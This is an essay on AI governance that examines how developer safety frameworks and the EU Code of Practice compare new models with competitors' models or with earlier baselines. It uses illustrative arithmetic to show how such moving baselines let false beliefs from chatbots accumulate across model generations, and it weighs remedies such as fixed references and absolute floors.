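AI developers already compare new models with existing ones under their safety policies, but those policies cover severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a major cyberattack, or escaping human control. They do not limit how many false beliefs a chatbot may cause. Many of these policies use marginal risk, the risk a new system adds to a stated baseline, rather than total risk.

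*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* identifies two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper reviews developers' policies and finds that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use. It warns that with a post-AI baseline, each model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

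For beliefs, the pre-AI baseline would be either searching without AI or doing no research. The post-AI baseline would be the most misleading chatbot that people can already use. This is nearly the opposite of the recommendation for drugs, which is to compare a new treatment with the best one available.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) reviewed company policies in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in London. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework, and at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

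| Company and date of policy | Role of other companies' models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones. It would then press the US government to regulate. |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this does not meaningfully raise overall risk. It would announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. |
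| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model is critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including models that anyone can download. |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, such as internet search. |

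Companies often revise these policies. In February 2025, for instance, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, also leaves some room for comparisons with rivals. Williams and colleagues read it as permitting comparisons with openly available models when a company decides how well to protect its own model from theft and tampering. They find it less clear whether a company may use such comparisons to relax other safety measures. The Code also treats models more leniently if they are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This would permit drift if each model accepted this way could serve as the reference for the next, because a "similarly safe" model could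 be slightly less safe than its reference.

### The case for a moving baseline

Comparing a new model with the one before it measures what the release changes. If ten million people use one chatbot and a company replaces it with another, the difference between the two is the effect of the replacement. Comparing the new chatbot with search in 2023 would mix this effect with changes that happened years earlier.

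Total risk may also be impossible to measure. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing an AI system with the process it would replace, because the correct answers needed to judge either one are often missing, expensive or unknowable. This argument is persuasive for catastrophes, which are rare and impossible to study in a randomised trial. It is weaker for beliefs about established facts, because researchers can check the answers and include a group that looks nothing up.

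The most contested argument is that holding back achieves little if others don't. Anthropic argues in its policy that if a rival has already released a dangerous model without safeguards, Anthropic would add little risk by lowering its own safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, adds that a fixed standard could put careful developers at a disadvantage, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI.

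Whether this argument works depends on how the harm occurs. A terrorist who can choose any model needs only one with weak safeguards, so a second such model may add little. But most people with a question about an election are not looking for the most misleading chatbot. Suppose one company's chatbot gives users 5 new false beliefs per 100 sessions, its rival's gives them 8, and the first company has 10 million sessions. If the first company lets its accuracy fall to the rival's level, those sessions produce 800,000 false beliefs instead of 500,000. If it loses a fifth of the sessions to the rival by staying more accurate, the 10 million sessions produce 8 million × 0.05 + 2 million × 0.08 = 560,000 false beliefs, which is still 240,000 fewer than if its accuracy had fallen.

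### Objections to it

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that small increases in risk can compound, which it calls "risk creep". Williams and colleagues write that standards could erode either because many companies each accept a slightly higher risk until the total is large, or because one careless company prompts the others to lower their safeguards all at once. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits the second kind of decline, but its safeguards could still fall to just above those of the least careful company.

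To use this kind of baseline properly, a company has to know how capable the rival's model is, whether its safeguards are weaker, and whether copying them would increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish this. Developers keep some safeguards secret and may exaggerate their models' abilities in public. They also struggle to assess their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. A rival's model should be easier to check when the risk concerns beliefs, because anyone can ask two public chatbots the same questions. Finding out what users come to believe still requires a trial.

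Some harms also grow with the number of people exposed. Williams and colleagues give the examples of bad health advice, harm to mental health and assistance with suicide. False beliefs belong in this group because if a second company makes its chatbot as misleading as the first company's, that chatbot misleads a second set of users.

Even for catastrophes, a small marginal risk is not necessarily reassuring. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the concept an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. One reason to share the concern is that a marginal risk can be small because the total risk is already high. If three developers each have an independent 90% chance of causing a disaster, the first two make it 99% likely, and the third adds only 0.9 percentage points.

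Williams and colleagues raise a related problem in law. Suppose a worker works in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure in that mine. Some courts would still hold every owner liable. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe more generally that emerging AI safety practices often fit badly with established risk management, or may undermine it.

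Accumulation is the main problem from severe risks that also applies to beliefs. The argument that one more careless company makes little difference does not apply well to beliefs, because each company's users are exposed to that company's errors.

### When search drifts too

Comparing every chatbot with search, instead of with the previous chatbot, would prevent this drift if search stayed the same. But many results pages now include AI summaries. Olivas-Martinez and colleagues list changes in a comparator's dose among the reasons its effect may change between trials, and the growing share of results pages with AI summaries is a similar change in search.

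A chatbot that would fail when compared with search without AI can pass when compared with search that includes misleading AI summaries. In the earlier example, the chatbot's disadvantage falls inside the margin once summaries supply more than about 17% of searchers' answers.

Search can also pass errors from one generation of chatbots to the next. Suppose that companies may release any chatbot that raises false belief by no more than 0.05 compared with search at the time, and that they use the whole allowance. If a share *a* of searchers' answers comes from AI summaries as misleading as the last chatbot, and the other answers are as good as before, then

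new chatbot = *a* × last chatbot + 0.05

where both chatbots' effects are relative to search without AI. The long-run effect is 0.05 / (1 − *a*).

| Share of searchers' answers from AI | Rise in false belief with the fifth chatbot | Long-run rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.115 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 0.205 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.25 | No limit |

If search contains no AI, the comparator stays fixed and the losses don't accumulate. If all searchers' answers come from AI, comparing with search is the same as comparing with the last chatbot, and the loss reaches 0.25 after five generations. Between these extremes, ordinary web pages limit the drift, but only if AI hasn't written them. A website that publishes a chatbot's mistakes raises *a* even when the results page has no AI summary.

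These numbers are invented, and the drift could go the other way. If AI summaries are more accurate than the pages people would otherwise have read, search becomes a stricter comparator each year.

### Ways to limit the drift

The table applies several rules to the earlier example, in which search raises knowledge by 0.30 and each chatbot is 0.05 worse than the last. It assumes that trials measure these differences exactly.

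| Rule for accepting a chatbot | First chatbot rejected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.10 worse than the last chatbot | None of the five | Losses add up |
| Less than 0.10 worse than search in its original form | Chatbot 2 | The reference goes out of date |
| At least 0.12 better than looking nothing up | Chatbot 4 | Much of the benefit can disappear first |
| Losses since the start add up to less than 0.10 | Chatbot 2 | Somebody has to keep the account |
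| Every third chatbot less than 0.10 worse than search without AI | Chatbot 3 | Losses go unnoticed between tests |
| At least as good as the best system so far | Chatbot 1 | No room for a slightly worse tool with other advantages |

The most direct remedy is a fixed reference. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the reference drug's original placebo-controlled trials, not just on a later comparison with another drug. For chatbots, the reference could be a saved version of search or an old model whose weights anyone can download, so no company can withdraw it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before considering safeguards. But a fixed reference lacks information about later events, so researchers would have to use it only for questions about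 older facts or update its sources without changing anything else.

An absolute floor doesn't depend on any earlier system. It could require a minimum gain in knowledge compared with looking nothing up, and a maximum number of new false beliefs. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to intolerable harms, including persuasion and manipulation, and recommends leaving a margin of safety for uncertainty. In a trial, that would mean requiring the whole confidence interval, not just the estimate, to be on the safe side of each limit. A floor works best alongside another rule, because otherwise a very good tool could get much worse before anyone had to act.

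A cumulative allowance gives the same answer as a fixed reference when trials measure effects exactly, but it is harder to apply to real trials. If regulators counted the worst loss within each chatbot's interval against the allowance, a trial with 2,100 people per group would use up 0.06 even if the chatbot were as good as its predecessor. Two such chatbots would exceed an allowance of 0.10. If regulators counted only the estimated loss, errors would build up from trial to trial. Competing companies would also have to share the allowance, or each could use all of it, so a public body would need to track the total. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* also addresses the total when it recommends that developers be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

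Periodic comparisons with people not using AI would reveal drift in chatbots and in search. These comparisons are easy to run in a half-hour session, because researchers can give one group search without AI and another group nothing. They are harder to run over several months because, as AI spreads, fewer people will have kept the habits they had without it. A group that gives up AI for a trial therefore won't show what people would have believed if AI had never become common.

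Researchers can also test several generations at once. A similar problem arises in medicine when researchers shorten a course of treatment step by step and compare each version only with the last. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* proposes testing all the lengths in one trial. A chatbot trial could include the newest model, an old one, search without AI and a group that looks nothing up. Everybody would answer the same questions in the same month, so differences between trials could not hide a decline.

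European rail regulation has a rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", for new systems. Williams and colleagues explain that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The rule allows no loss of safety, and every improvement in the state of the art raises the standard for the next system. But if "globally" means on balance, a chatbot could make up for more errors about voting by making fewer about history, so a trial would still need separate limits for the most serious errors.

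The rule is also hard to test literally. With a margin of zero, researchers would have to prove that the new chatbot is better, and an equally good one would pass only 2.5% of the time. Requiring only that the estimate be no worse is more practical. With 2,100 people per group, an equally good chatbot would then pass half the time, and one that is 0.05 worse would pass about 5% of the time. Five chatbots in a row, each 0.05 worse than the last, would be extremely unlikely to all pass, but half of all equally good chatbots would fail. Larger trials would not change that, so a company with an equally good chatbot would need another reason to replace the old one, such as lower cost, and a regulator willing to allow a small margin for it. The regulator should count that margin against a fixed reference so that the next company can't use it again.
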